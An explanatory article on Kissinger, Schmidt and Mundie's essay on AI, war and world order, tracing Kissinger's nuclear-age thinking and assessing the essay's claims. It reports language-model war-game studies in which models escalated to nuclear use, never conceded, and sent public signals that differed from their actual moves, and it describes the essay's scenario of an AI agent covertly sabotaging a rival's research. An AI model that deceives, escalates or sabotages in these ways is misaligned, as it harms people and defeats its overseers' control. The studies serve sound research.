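# Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie's "War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"

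## How Kissinger came to write about AI, 2018 to 2023

*War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is an essay by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie on what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to war, diplomacy and the state. Foreign Affairs, an American journal of international relations, published it in November 2024, a year after Kissinger died at 100. Kissinger had been national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. Schmidt had run Google, and Mundie had been chief research and strategy officer at Microsoft. The essay adapts their book *Genesis*, which came out the same month.

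### Ideas from the nuclear age

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie use terms that Kissinger had used since the 1950s. The first is the Westphalian system, the international order of sovereign states, which historians conventionally date to the treaties of 1648. No government stands above these states, so each must look after its own safety. One way to do so is to maintain a balance of power, in which no state is strong enough to dominate the rest. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Kissinger still said that governments must above all prevent any one of them from reaching a "hegemonial position". But a state that arms only to keep this balance may alarm its neighbours. In this security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

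Nuclear weapons made the dilemma far more dangerous. The American answer was deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with losses greater than any gain. In 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the Council that the United States would rely on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. Segal recounts in *Kissinger on Cyberspace* that many experts feared this made nuclear war more likely. The Council then convened a study group with Kissinger, a young Harvard academic, as its study director. His book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) came out of that group.

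Kissinger argued that nobody would believe Dulles's threat in a small war. *How Henry A. Kissinger's Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy Moved Away* (Gyamba, 2026) describes the result as a blank cheque for minor Soviet aggression. In a passage that Michael Krepon reproduced in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), Kissinger wrote that deterrence is greatest "when military strength is coupled with the willingness to employ it". He therefore wanted the United States to be ready to fight limited wars, if necessary with small nuclear weapons against military targets, while diplomats made the limits clear to the other side. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau liked the fusion of military and political thinking but doubted that the limits would hold. He argued that war develops a logic of its own and that leaders on both sides would need unfailing self-restraint. Kissinger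 later moved a long way towards his critics, and by 2007, Gyamba notes, he had joined a bipartisan call for a world without nuclear weapons.

In office Kissinger faced a different problem, because more weapons no longer brought proportionately more security, as he explained in his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*. By 1969 the Soviet arsenal was approaching parity with the American one, and the two countries were living under mutual assured destruction (MAD), meaning that neither could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, met privately in the White House, at first to exchange views and from 1971 to negotiate in detail. Their talks led to a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year freeze on additional offensive missiles, both of which Nixon signed in Moscow in May 1972. These agreements are examples of arms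 control, in which rivals accept formal or tacit limits on the weapons they build, spread or use.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty shows how arms control can ease a security dilemma. A missile shield, though defensive, threatens a rival whose safety rests on its power to retaliate, and the rival's obvious response is to build more missiles. In a June 1972 briefing quoted by the National Security Archive, Kissinger told Congress that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". But in 1969 he and Nixon had proposed a missile defence system of their own, according to the Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*.

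### From the Enlightenment essay to *The Age of AI*

Kissinger first turned to digital technology in *World Order* (2014), which has about twenty pages on cyberspace. He prescribed a mix of deterrence and mutual restraint. Segal points out that Kissinger also saw a weakness in the American position, since Washington asked China for restraint it did not seem prepared to exercise itself.

Kissinger first encountered AI by accident, at a conference lecture he was trying to avoid. Schmidt, whom he did not know well, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. The speaker described a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Bove (2023), in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, places the lecture at the 2016 Bilderberg meeting, while Kissinger's own account suggests 2015.

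Kissinger's *How the Enlightenment Ends*, which The Atlantic published in June 2018, grew out of that lecture and the informal discussions he organised afterwards. He argued that the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights that a new technology, printing, then spread, whereas AI is a potentially dominating technology that does not yet have a philosophy. He worried that AI may misinterpret instructions because it lacks context, as when Tay, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation, began making racist remarks. It may also change how people think, since a program that plays Go only to win takes away the game's other purposes. Finally, it may reach correct results that nobody can explain, leaving societies unable to interpret their own world.

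In the 2018 essay, Kissinger overstated the difference between automation and AI when he wrote that automation deals with means whereas AI "establishes its own objectives". The designers of the game-playing programs he discussed had given them a single objective, to win. Schmidt was more careful in the 2021 lecture. He said that AI did what humans asked of it, and he estimated that systems able to choose their own problems were about fifteen years away. The 2018 essay hardly mentions war. Kissinger complained that governments were more likely to study AI's security uses than its effect on the human condition, and his one request to Washington was a presidential commission of eminent thinkers.

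*The Age of AI* (2021), which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at MIT, gave security a more prominent place. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kissinger summarised its recommendations: the country should assemble a group of leading figures to study the uncertainties, companies should examine the implications of their discoveries as well as the technical results, and states should start talking to one another about restraints. Schmidt added the book's most concrete military concern, weapons that launch automatically on warning. In a fast cyberwar, humans may have no time to decide, and a computer could start a war by mistake. He wanted to have the discussion before a disaster, whereas nuclear doctrine had come after Hiroshima.

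Kissinger saw two obstacles. The first is that AI, unlike nuclear technology, is neither large nor countable. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* connects this to the security dilemma, in which two sides that can only guess at each other's capacities both build up rapidly as a precaution. The second obstacle is that a government warning an adversary about a danger during talks may reveal a capability the adversary had not yet developed.

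In his last years, Kissinger got to know more of the people building AI. Schmidt introduced him to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. When Amodei invited him to try a model, Kissinger asked it to design a religion that would spread rapidly. The model's detailed plan convinced him of the technology's power, according to Schmidt's account in Losey (2025), *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*. In May 2023 Kissinger told CBS that he was trying to call attention to the importance of AI, as he had done with nuclear weapons. He also called it "a totally new problem intellectually", because in earlier arms races strategists could at least form plausible theories of how to prevail.

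### "The Path to AI Arms Control"

Kissinger published his fullest policy proposal on 13 October 2023, less than seven weeks before his death, with Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of nuclear strategy and US–China rivalry. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) start from the claim that only the United States and China have the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They argue that this gives the two countries a narrow window in which to agree on guidelines.

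Elon Musk had by then called for a six-month pause in AI development, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for abolishing AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus for control by a global governmental body. Kissinger and Allison expect all three proposals to fail because each requires leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They point to similar plans that failed after 1945. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, proposed sharing the atomic bomb with Stalin and Churchill under joint great-power control. A committee under Dean Acheson developed this into a plan for a United Nations authority that alone would own atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch took the plan to the UN in 1946, the Soviet representative rejected it, and three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Even Britain and France, which had American protection, built nuclear forces.

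Kissinger and Allison conclude from this that no great power that feared a rival's use of a new technology has ever forgone developing it. Their examples are all nuclear, which is thin support for a claim about all of history. The examples do show that the superpowers would not renounce missile defences in advance but agreed to limits once both had worked on them. This is a difficult precedent for AI, because Kissinger and Allison also hold that restraint must come early.

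That urgency is one of three differences they see between AI and nuclear weapons:

- Governments led the development of nuclear technology. Private companies lead in AI, and as they trade risks against rewards they will give too little weight to national interests.
- Nuclear weapons were physical objects that took a complex infrastructure to make, so each side could count the other's. AI is digital, and its deployment is difficult to observe.
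- Arms control took decades. AI spreads too fast for lengthy negotiations, and restraints have to come before states build it into their security structures.

The first proposals are domestic. Every company that trains new models should set up a group to analyse their human and geopolitical implications. The president and Congress should create a national commission of nonpartisan former leaders from business, Congress, the military and intelligence to propose mandatory safeguards. These would include continuous assessment of the computing power that training requires, and stress tests for extreme risks before companies release a model. The commission would follow the example of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had led.

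Next, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping would talk privately, perhaps around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he assesses the risks, what his country is doing to prevent catastrophic applications, and how he keeps domestic companies from exporting risks. An advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and other experts would prepare later rounds. Diplomats call this Track II, meaning that governments do not formally endorse the participants, who can speak more freely. In the long run, countries with advanced AI programmes would negotiate an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

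Kissinger and Allison reject Marcus's global body and then ask for an agency, which is less contradictory than it seems. The authority proposed in 1946 would have owned the weapons, whereas the IAEA inspects facilities that remain under national control. A harder problem is that inspectors need something to inspect, and Kissinger and Allison have just argued that AI cannot be counted. The best candidate in their text is computing capacity, which is physical and, by their account, concentrated in two countries, though Washington was trying to deny it to Beijing.

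### The export-control objection

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. A month after Kissinger and Allison's article, the Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), a commentary from Australia, doubted that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a non-proliferation regime while enforcing "a regime of counter-proliferation that specifically targets China". It distinguished two kinds of containment. The chip controls belong to the first, George Kennan's Cold War policy of holding back a rival power. The second, taken from the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, means holding back a dangerous technology for everyone's sake, and it needs China's help. Beijing had already retaliated in July 2023 by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers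 use.

Kissinger and Allison say that China lags in advanced semiconductors but has the essentials to move ahead, and they never mention the controls. They cite the general precedent that deadly adversaries found "islands of shared interests". In *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) later explained this precedent in reply to those who call talks with China a fool's errand. Each superpower would have most liked a nuclear monopoly, then a duopoly, then a small group of nuclear powers, so both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. Each also gained from the other's tight control over launches, so it was in Washington's interest for Moscow to have electronic locks like those on American warheads. Allison also reports in that paper that American security experts agree almost unanimously that the United States must stay ahead in AI.

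Kissinger's own record offers a better reply to the objection than the article does. Three weeks before the Moscow summit of 1972, Nixon resumed bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and mined its harbours. The Soviet leaders received him anyway because they needed the agreements, which shows that pressure and negotiation can coexist. But those talks rested on rough parity in the weapons under discussion, and the chip controls are meant to prevent parity. Kissinger had said in 2021 that no country will accept another's monopoly in a major technology. At the same event, Schmidt praised the Trump administration for restricting China's access to advanced chipmaking tools. The objection is therefore strongest against the most ambitious part of the plan, a joint regime with an inspection agency. It is weaker against an exchange of views or a promise to keep humans in charge of launch decisions,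 because a country that is behind gives up little by agreeing to either.

### The making of *Genesis*

Losey reports, from an interview with Schmidt, that Kissinger was writing *Genesis* at the same time as the article with Allison and finished the last chapter the week before he died on 29 November 2023. So his contribution to the 2024 essay reflects AI as it stood in 2023. Little, Brown published the book on 19 November 2024, with Eleanor Runde as a named collaborator and a foreword by the historian Niall Ferguson.

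*Genesis: Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* has eight chapters in three parts. "In the Beginning" covers discovery, the brain and reality, "The Four Branches" covers politics, security, prosperity and science, and "The Tree of Life" has a single chapter on strategy. The essay draws on chapter 5, "Security". Its closing passage, which compares AI in security affairs to the mediator in a contentious divorce, appears almost word for word on pages 135 and 136 of the book. In the book, the authors say it is their "belief, and hope" that human self-interest may prepare people to accept such a mediator. The *Foreign Affairs* version omits that phrase.

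## The essay of November 2024: the AI race and the conduct of war

Kissinger and colleagues argue that rival states may endanger one another while they are still competing to build the most powerful AI. They also argue that armies with such systems will fight differently.

### The race for superintelligence

"War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" bases its argument about an AI race on the existing distrust among the major powers and on their leaders' belief that a small tactical advantage, which AI could supply, could decide a future war. If one power obtained superintelligence, a hypothetical AI more intelligent than any human, the essay says its logical first wish might be to make sure that nobody else got it. It might also assume that its rival, facing the same stakes, was thinking the same way. Each side would then have a reason to move first, even if neither had done anything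 hostile.

From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and it did not attack the Soviet programme to keep its monopoly. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares those years with the present. The American company Anthropic had recently built Mythos, a model that finds weaknesses in software well enough to threaten most cybersecurity systems, and he expected China to lack an equivalent for at least six months. Ferguson calls American self-restraint a striking feature of the late 1940s, but he doubts that Beijing will count on the same restraint now and thinks it may decide to act first. On this reading, the weaker side's fears can start a conflict whatever the stronger side intends.

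Short of war, a state could use its AI to hold back a competitor's. The authors' model is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that is believed to have wrecked about one in five of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. An AI agent could damage a competitor's research in the same way and conceal what it had done, leaving the scientists there to "chase shadows". It could also fill the competitor's media with disinformation alarming enough to turn the public against AI. Schmidt later co-wrote a proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), that uses the threat of sabotage as a deterrent.

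States and companies that fear all this will hide what they are doing. They may stop publishing, move their computers into bunkers, or release false results to mislead others. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie cite Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on atomic fission. He correctly inferred that the United States was building a bomb. The example only half supports their point, because the silence revealed the project. Flyorov still could not tell how far the Americans had got, which is what a rival in a race most needs to know.

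The authors doubt that anyone could measure a lead in AI, even without secrecy. Many small models may be able to compete with a large one, just as a swarm of drones might neutralise an aircraft carrier without being able to sink it. A country may be ahead in one use of AI and behind in another. A sudden breakthrough could also reverse the order of the competitors at a critical moment. Leaders who cannot tell where they stand will assume the worst, put speed and secrecy before safety, and perhaps deploy AI too early to deter interference.

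These steps are in tension. If a lead is often illusory and a breakthrough can overturn it, a government in second place can still recover and has room to take more care. The argument still holds because it is about fear, and leaders may race for a decisive lead even if they are wrong about it. But it holds only if superintelligence looks achievable and each side believes that the winner could shut the other out.

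### When racing pays

An example with made-up payoffs shows how much depends on these beliefs. Countries A and B each choose either restraint (slower development with more safety checks) or racing. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better. In the first table, a country that races alone wins a large prize.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
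| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back too. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The second table differs only in the payoff for racing alone, which falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because a hastily built system is dangerous to its owner or because the lead would not last.

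| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is now stable, because a country that abandons it sees its payoff drop from 3 to 2. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that stops alone sees its payoff drop from 1 to 0. Robert Jervis (1978) discusses both games in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* and calls this one the Stag Hunt, after a story in Rousseau. The hunters would all rather catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts the others will leave to chase a rabbit.

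A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B to restrain. If p is the probability that B restrains, restraint gives A an average of 3p and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. If leaders fear that there is, in the essay's words, "no such thing as second place", they might value falling behind at −4 instead of 0. Restraint is then better only when p is above five sixths, or about 83 per cent. Secrecy makes it hard to be that confident, so two countries that both prefer restraint may race anyway.

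Jervis thought this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. His example was the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Much of today's argument about AI repeats this disagreement.

Even in the first table, restraint can last if the countries expect to face the same choice repeatedly. If each would respond to a breach by racing forever after, restraint is rational as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. A superintelligence that settled the contest permanently would remove the later rounds, which is why the idea of a finishing line matters so much to the essay's argument.

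Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had language models play a game that ended at the first attack and had the same ranking of payoffs as the first table. An attack ended 65 per cent of games when the models did not know how long the game would last, and every game when they knew there would be exactly ten rounds. The share of games ending in an attack fell to 42.5 per cent when the models could exchange non-binding public messages. Chupilkin does not claim that states would behave like this, but the pattern fits the theory. It also suggests that talks can help when neither side can enforce a promise.

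Jervis adds that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, or when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The race argument is strongest when neither condition holds.

Kissinger and colleagues are inconsistent on the first condition. Their sabotage scenario needs attackers who can get in unseen, yet in discussing war they suggest that AI could allow cyber defences to match cyber attacks. Evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers have the advantage for now. Ferguson reports that Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls. He cites the analyst Naveen Krishnan, who argues that an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to find and repair all of them. Ferguson adds that the advantage may return to defenders over time.

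The second condition looks harder to meet. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to Mythos so that they could secure their software, but attackers can use the same kind of search to find flaws to exploit. From outside, a data centre that trains models for medicine looks much like one that trains them for war. If defenders did catch up, rivals would still alarm each other, but a country that was behind could protect its own programme and wait.

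### Speed, precision and intentions

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie begin their argument about war by claiming that, for almost all of history, each side could know with reasonable certainty where the enemy's forces were and what they could do. This knowledge gave leaders some sense of security and allowed them to limit the killing. Speed and mobility were among the most predictable capabilities until someone found a way to increase them.

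The main example is the fall of Constantinople. In 1452 a Hungarian engineer offered Emperor Constantine XI a giant cannon to defend the city's walls, which had held for a thousand years. The emperor turned him down. The engineer then redesigned the gun so that 60 oxen and 400 men could move it, and sold it to the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II, whose army breached the walls in 55 days. The essay gives Napoleon's campaigns, Prussia's use of railways and the German blitzkrieg as similar later examples. These examples conflict with the essay's opening claim, because in each one the losing side misjudged what its enemy could do. AI may make war harder to predict, but war has always been uncertain, as the Prussian theorist Clausewitz is best known for stressing.

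The authors then forecast that AI will direct whole fleets of drones, which will split up and regroup like special forces. They say conventional guns will hardly be able to stop the drones, so defenders will turn to weapons that fire beams of energy. They also predict that AI will make weapons far more precise and narrow the gap between what a commander intends and what happens. The authors state most of these forecasts without qualification, though their mention of interstellar fleets is plainly speculation.

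The American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026 offers some support for the forecast about speed. The Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, using Palantir's Maven software and Anthropic's Claude model. Ferguson thinks the press almost certainly exaggerated AI's part. He also points out that the campaign quickly used up certain American munitions, and that Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz mostly with threats, a few drone strikes and mines. Finding and hitting targets faster did not give Washington a way to counter the closure.

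Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie argue that if precision lets both sides destroy almost anything, a government learns little from counting weapons and has to work out what its adversary intends. They see the nuclear age as an early version of this. But they also expect that leaders will be unable to trust even their most solid intelligence, so intentions would be hardest to read when they mattered most.

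Sticher makes the opposite forecast in *War and peace in the age of AI*. Despite the current attention to disinformation, she expects decision-makers to have better information about their adversaries' intentions and actions. She thinks this will fundamentally change international politics, because uncertainty shapes how states deal with one another. Her article has almost the same title as the essay but is not a reply to it.

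The war in Ukraine supports the claim about actions. In a Foreign Affairs article, Mark Milley, America's most senior military officer until 2023, and Schmidt describe Russian units there as under constant observation. Intentions are harder to observe. A satellite or drone can show that a brigade has moved, but its commander may not yet have decided whether to attack.

### Whether AI would make war less deadly

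Kissinger and colleagues suggest that people may stop being the main targets. AI could remove humans from the fighting entirely and make war less deadly but perhaps no less decisive. Territory alone would probably not provoke an AI to attack, but data centres and other digital infrastructure could. A side would surrender once its "shield of silicon" could no longer protect its technology and, finally, its people. This is speculation, and they mostly word it that way. In the same pages, they also predict machines that can kill humans with great precision and "limitless impact".

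Ferguson, who wrote the foreword to *Genesis*, expects AI to increase deaths in war. He is responding to techno-optimists who say it will sharply reduce wartime death rates, but his reasoning also applies to the essay. He argues that AI has already made drones more lethal in Ukraine, where mortality at the front is exceptionally high by historical standards, and that more accurate missiles will kill more soldiers. He adds that using AI has not made Russia less inclined to attack civilians. Commanders with AI may also sacrifice their own men more readily, he argues, as chess programs sacrifice pieces more readily than grandmasters do.

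Ferguson gives no casualty figures, and on the Ukrainian front the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of cheap drones and artillery. The chess comparison is weaker still, since a commander answers to people who care whether soldiers live. His central point is nevertheless sound. An accurate weapon kills whomever its user aims at, so accuracy saves lives when it replaces indiscriminate bombing but does not protect soldiers who are themselves the target. The hopeful version of the essay therefore depends on both sides having already replaced their soldiers with machines, a condition the authors leave vague.

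Governments would also have to accept defeat once their machines were gone. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, gives a historical argument against this. When a war threatens a state's existence and the two sides are technological equals, each answers the other's escalation until only large numbers of people can decide the war. History cannot rule out a new kind of war, but Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie do not explain why a government that had lost its drones would surrender instead of sending its citizens to fight. Hans Morgenthau doubted that the limits of a small nuclear war would hold, and his doubt applies here too.

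The computing infrastructure that states might target is rarely far from people. Ferguson thinks that China's most obvious move to pre-empt the United States would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He notes that China might not need to invade and could begin by collecting customs duties on the island's imports. This supports the idea that states will fight over computing infrastructure, but gives no reason to expect them to lose interest in territory.

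### What would make a machine stop fighting

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie write that wars have usually ended when one side could no longer bear the pain, and that leaders have held back because they knew their own shortcomings. A machine has no sense of pain. In their example, a chess program that had never learned how the game ends could play on to the last pawn. The program plays on because its designers left out a rule, so the point at which a machine stops may depend on what people build into it, though the essay does not pursue this possibility.

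Several researchers have since tested how language models behave in a crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then chose a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline.

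The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and won none of them against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won 75 per cent, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000.

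Payne's results also bear on Sticher's forecast, because the models often assessed their opponents well but still predicted their actions wrongly. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might conceal a real strike, but it predicted only a threat before GPT-5.2 carried out the strike.

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it, once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and a rule that simulated accidents moved it to the top. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals count these accidents as the model's own behaviour, although his text explains them. The scoring matters more, because whoever escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. The design therefore tended to make a model lose territory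 when it conceded. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and developers have since replaced all three models.

Other experiments suggest that small changes in the set-up can have large effects. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When the power was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played out a dispute over Greenland, and their rate of escalation rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent when the scenario emphasised coercion. These results cast doubt on the essay's opening suggestion that AI, "immune to fear and favor", could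 bring objectivity to strategy, because the models' advice varied with things that should not affect a sound judgement.

Researchers disagree about what causes the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the training texts, which contain a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about how to back down or tolerate defeat. They add that such games show how language models behave but reveal little about human leaders, who still control nuclear weapons. This limitation matters less for the essay's question, which is about machines.

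League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the games causes the escalation. Their AI players, which set their own goals and described their moves freely, found ways out of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and cannot say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's. They propose running a single model in a single scenario a few hundred times, changing only one of these two factors at a time.

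## World order, peace and restraint in the essay and in Genesis

After discussing war, Kissinger and colleagues ask who would hold power in a world with advanced AI, and whether machines could help keep the peace. They point out that the sovereign state is only a few centuries old and may not suit the age of AI. They describe four possible world orders. In two, states stay in charge, with either one state dominating or several balancing one another. In the other two, companies or small groups take over much of what states do now.

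### One dominant power or a new balance

If governments keep control of AI, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect either "hegemonic stasis", in which one state dominates and nobody can dislodge it, or a new equilibrium among states equipped with AI. They say little about what would determine which outcome follows. The main cause of instability they name is uneven adoption. They think the present order has lasted partly because of the "inherent equality of the players", and that a state would upset this order if it adopted the best AI well before the others.

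Although states are legally equal, they have seldom been equally powerful. The Westphalian system survived large inequalities because weaker states could ally against a stronger one. The main question is whether a lead in AI could grow so large that no alliance could offset it.

As The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported, Schmidt has described how that might happen. The first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities, would have "AI scientists" that work far faster than human ones, so even a lead of a few months could grow. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, sees the same possibility. If advanced models keep requiring huge amounts of money, energy and computing power, and can also speed up the development of their successors, the countries now behind will never catch up. Going by his figures, there seem to be two leaders.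 In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance, measured by clusters of specialised chips, and China had 15 per cent.

In a passage that Losey quotes, *Genesis* predicts "multiple installations of superior intelligence" rather than one supreme AI. It suggests that these systems could counterbalance one another and maintain an equilibrium better than humans can. But having several powerful systems does not guarantee a balance. In a classic balance of power, governments change sides when one state grows too strong, and *Genesis* does not explain why AIs would do the same.

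### Rule by companies or small groups

The corporate order would grow out of a contradiction in government policy. Governments support their own AI companies with money, diplomacy and military power, but they also answer to citizens who distrust monopolies. If governments cannot keep doing both, the companies might form alliances because their strengths are complementary or because they share a philosophy of how to develop AI. These alliances could take on functions of the state, governing networks of users instead of territory.

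As evidence that AI companies are already powerful, Segal notes that the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is enormous. Segal thinks AI companies could set technical standards before governments do, or cut a weaker state off from models and computing power during a tax dispute.

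His main example shows how much power governments still have. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even though American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Anthropic could refuse the government's terms, but it had no comparable way to punish the Pentagon. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China. A worldwide corporate order would require both governments to lose control and the companies to join forces. At present the companies are in a race with one another that Ferguson describes as barely controlled.

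The last of the four orders depends on open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Gangs, tribes or religious groups with second-rate but still substantial AI might administer, supply and defend themselves on a small scale. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie note that Christianity, Islam and Hinduism have all been larger and longer-lasting than any state. But these religions mostly existed alongside states, which collected the taxes and guarded the borders. A downloaded model gives a group knowledge but does not provide farmland, electricity or an army.

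Small groups could damage a state much more easily than they could replace one. Schmidt expects AI to find software vulnerabilities that no human can see. Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024) adds that non-state actors could use this ability for devastating attacks. Washington and Beijing therefore share this danger, and Mundie later based his proposals on it.

### AI as a mediator

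Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie also imagine machines that divide territory by calculation instead of fighting over it. They hope AI could similarly help human governments, whose leaders have always had to weigh their own country's interests against the global good. AI might analyze both in more detail and offer "globally optimal solutions" with a longer time horizon than people manage.

An invented dispute shows how this might work. Countries A and B both claim a river and a strip of border land, and each divides ten points between the river and the land according to how much it wants them. A gives the river 7 points and the land 3, while B does the reverse. If they split both in half, each country gets 5 points, but if A takes the river and B takes the land, each gets 7. Suspicious negotiators may miss this deal because neither side wants to reveal its priorities, but a machine that both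 sides trusted with that information would find it easily.

But A can gain by lying. Suppose the machine tries to give both countries equal scores, and A reports 4 points for the river and 6 for the land. A still gets the river, and the machine adds almost a quarter of the land to even out the reported scores. By its true priorities, A now has about 7.7 points, while B drops to 5.4. A cleverer machine might detect some lies, but countries would still be tempted to tell them.

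Even if both sides answer honestly, "optimal" can mean different things. If one settlement is worth 9 to A and 5 to B, and another is worth 6 to each, the first has the higher total and the second is more equal. Somebody has to tell the mediator whether a higher total or more equality matters more.

"War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" describes two dangers that could arise if AI mediation succeeded. The first is overconfidence in machines. People who had come to see the limits of their ability to correct themselves might find it hard to admit that they had given machines too much power. The second is a loss of confidence in humanity. If removing people from the process were enough to bring peace, then peace would always have been available, and knowing this would be "crushing to human pride".

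Overconfidence looks like the more practical danger, because a government that no longer makes its own judgements may not notice a bad settlement. Wars often continue because neither side trusts the other to keep terms that both could accept, but the fear about pride assumes that nobody has thought of the right terms. If a machine solved the problem of trust, perhaps by monitoring compliance, earlier negotiators would have less reason to feel humiliated, because they had no such tool.

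The essay ends by predicting that people may accept a "mechanical third party" in security because they know how self-interested humans are. The comparison with a divorce mediator leaves out some important differences. A couple can choose a mediator with no ties to either of them, and a court can enforce their agreement. Rival states have no such court, and one of them, or a company under its laws, would probably have built the machine. Even without selfish motives, a machine can favour one side because of its training. The experiments in which a model's advice on nuclear strikes changed with the language of the prompt are another reason for caution.

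Kissinger's career suggests that impartiality may matter less than he and his co-authors suppose. After the 1973 Middle East war he negotiated agreements between Israel and Egypt, even though the United States was arming Israel. It helped that Washington could offer aid and send monitors to the Sinai. An AI could suggest such terms, but a government would still have to provide the aid and the monitors.

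According to The Washington Times (2024), *Genesis* says that no single culture should dictate the morality of the machines on which another relies, and that machines would have to learn different rules in each country. American and Chinese systems trained this way might produce different judgments about what is fair. A mediator between the two countries would need principles that both accept, but those principles are a large part of what the countries would be negotiating.

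### Proposals for restraint

The essay is mostly a diagnosis. Its closest thing to a recommendation is that the use of AI in strategy should preserve human judgement, which the authors consider essential to the responsible use of force. Their proposals are in *Genesis* and in the talks and interviews that followed.

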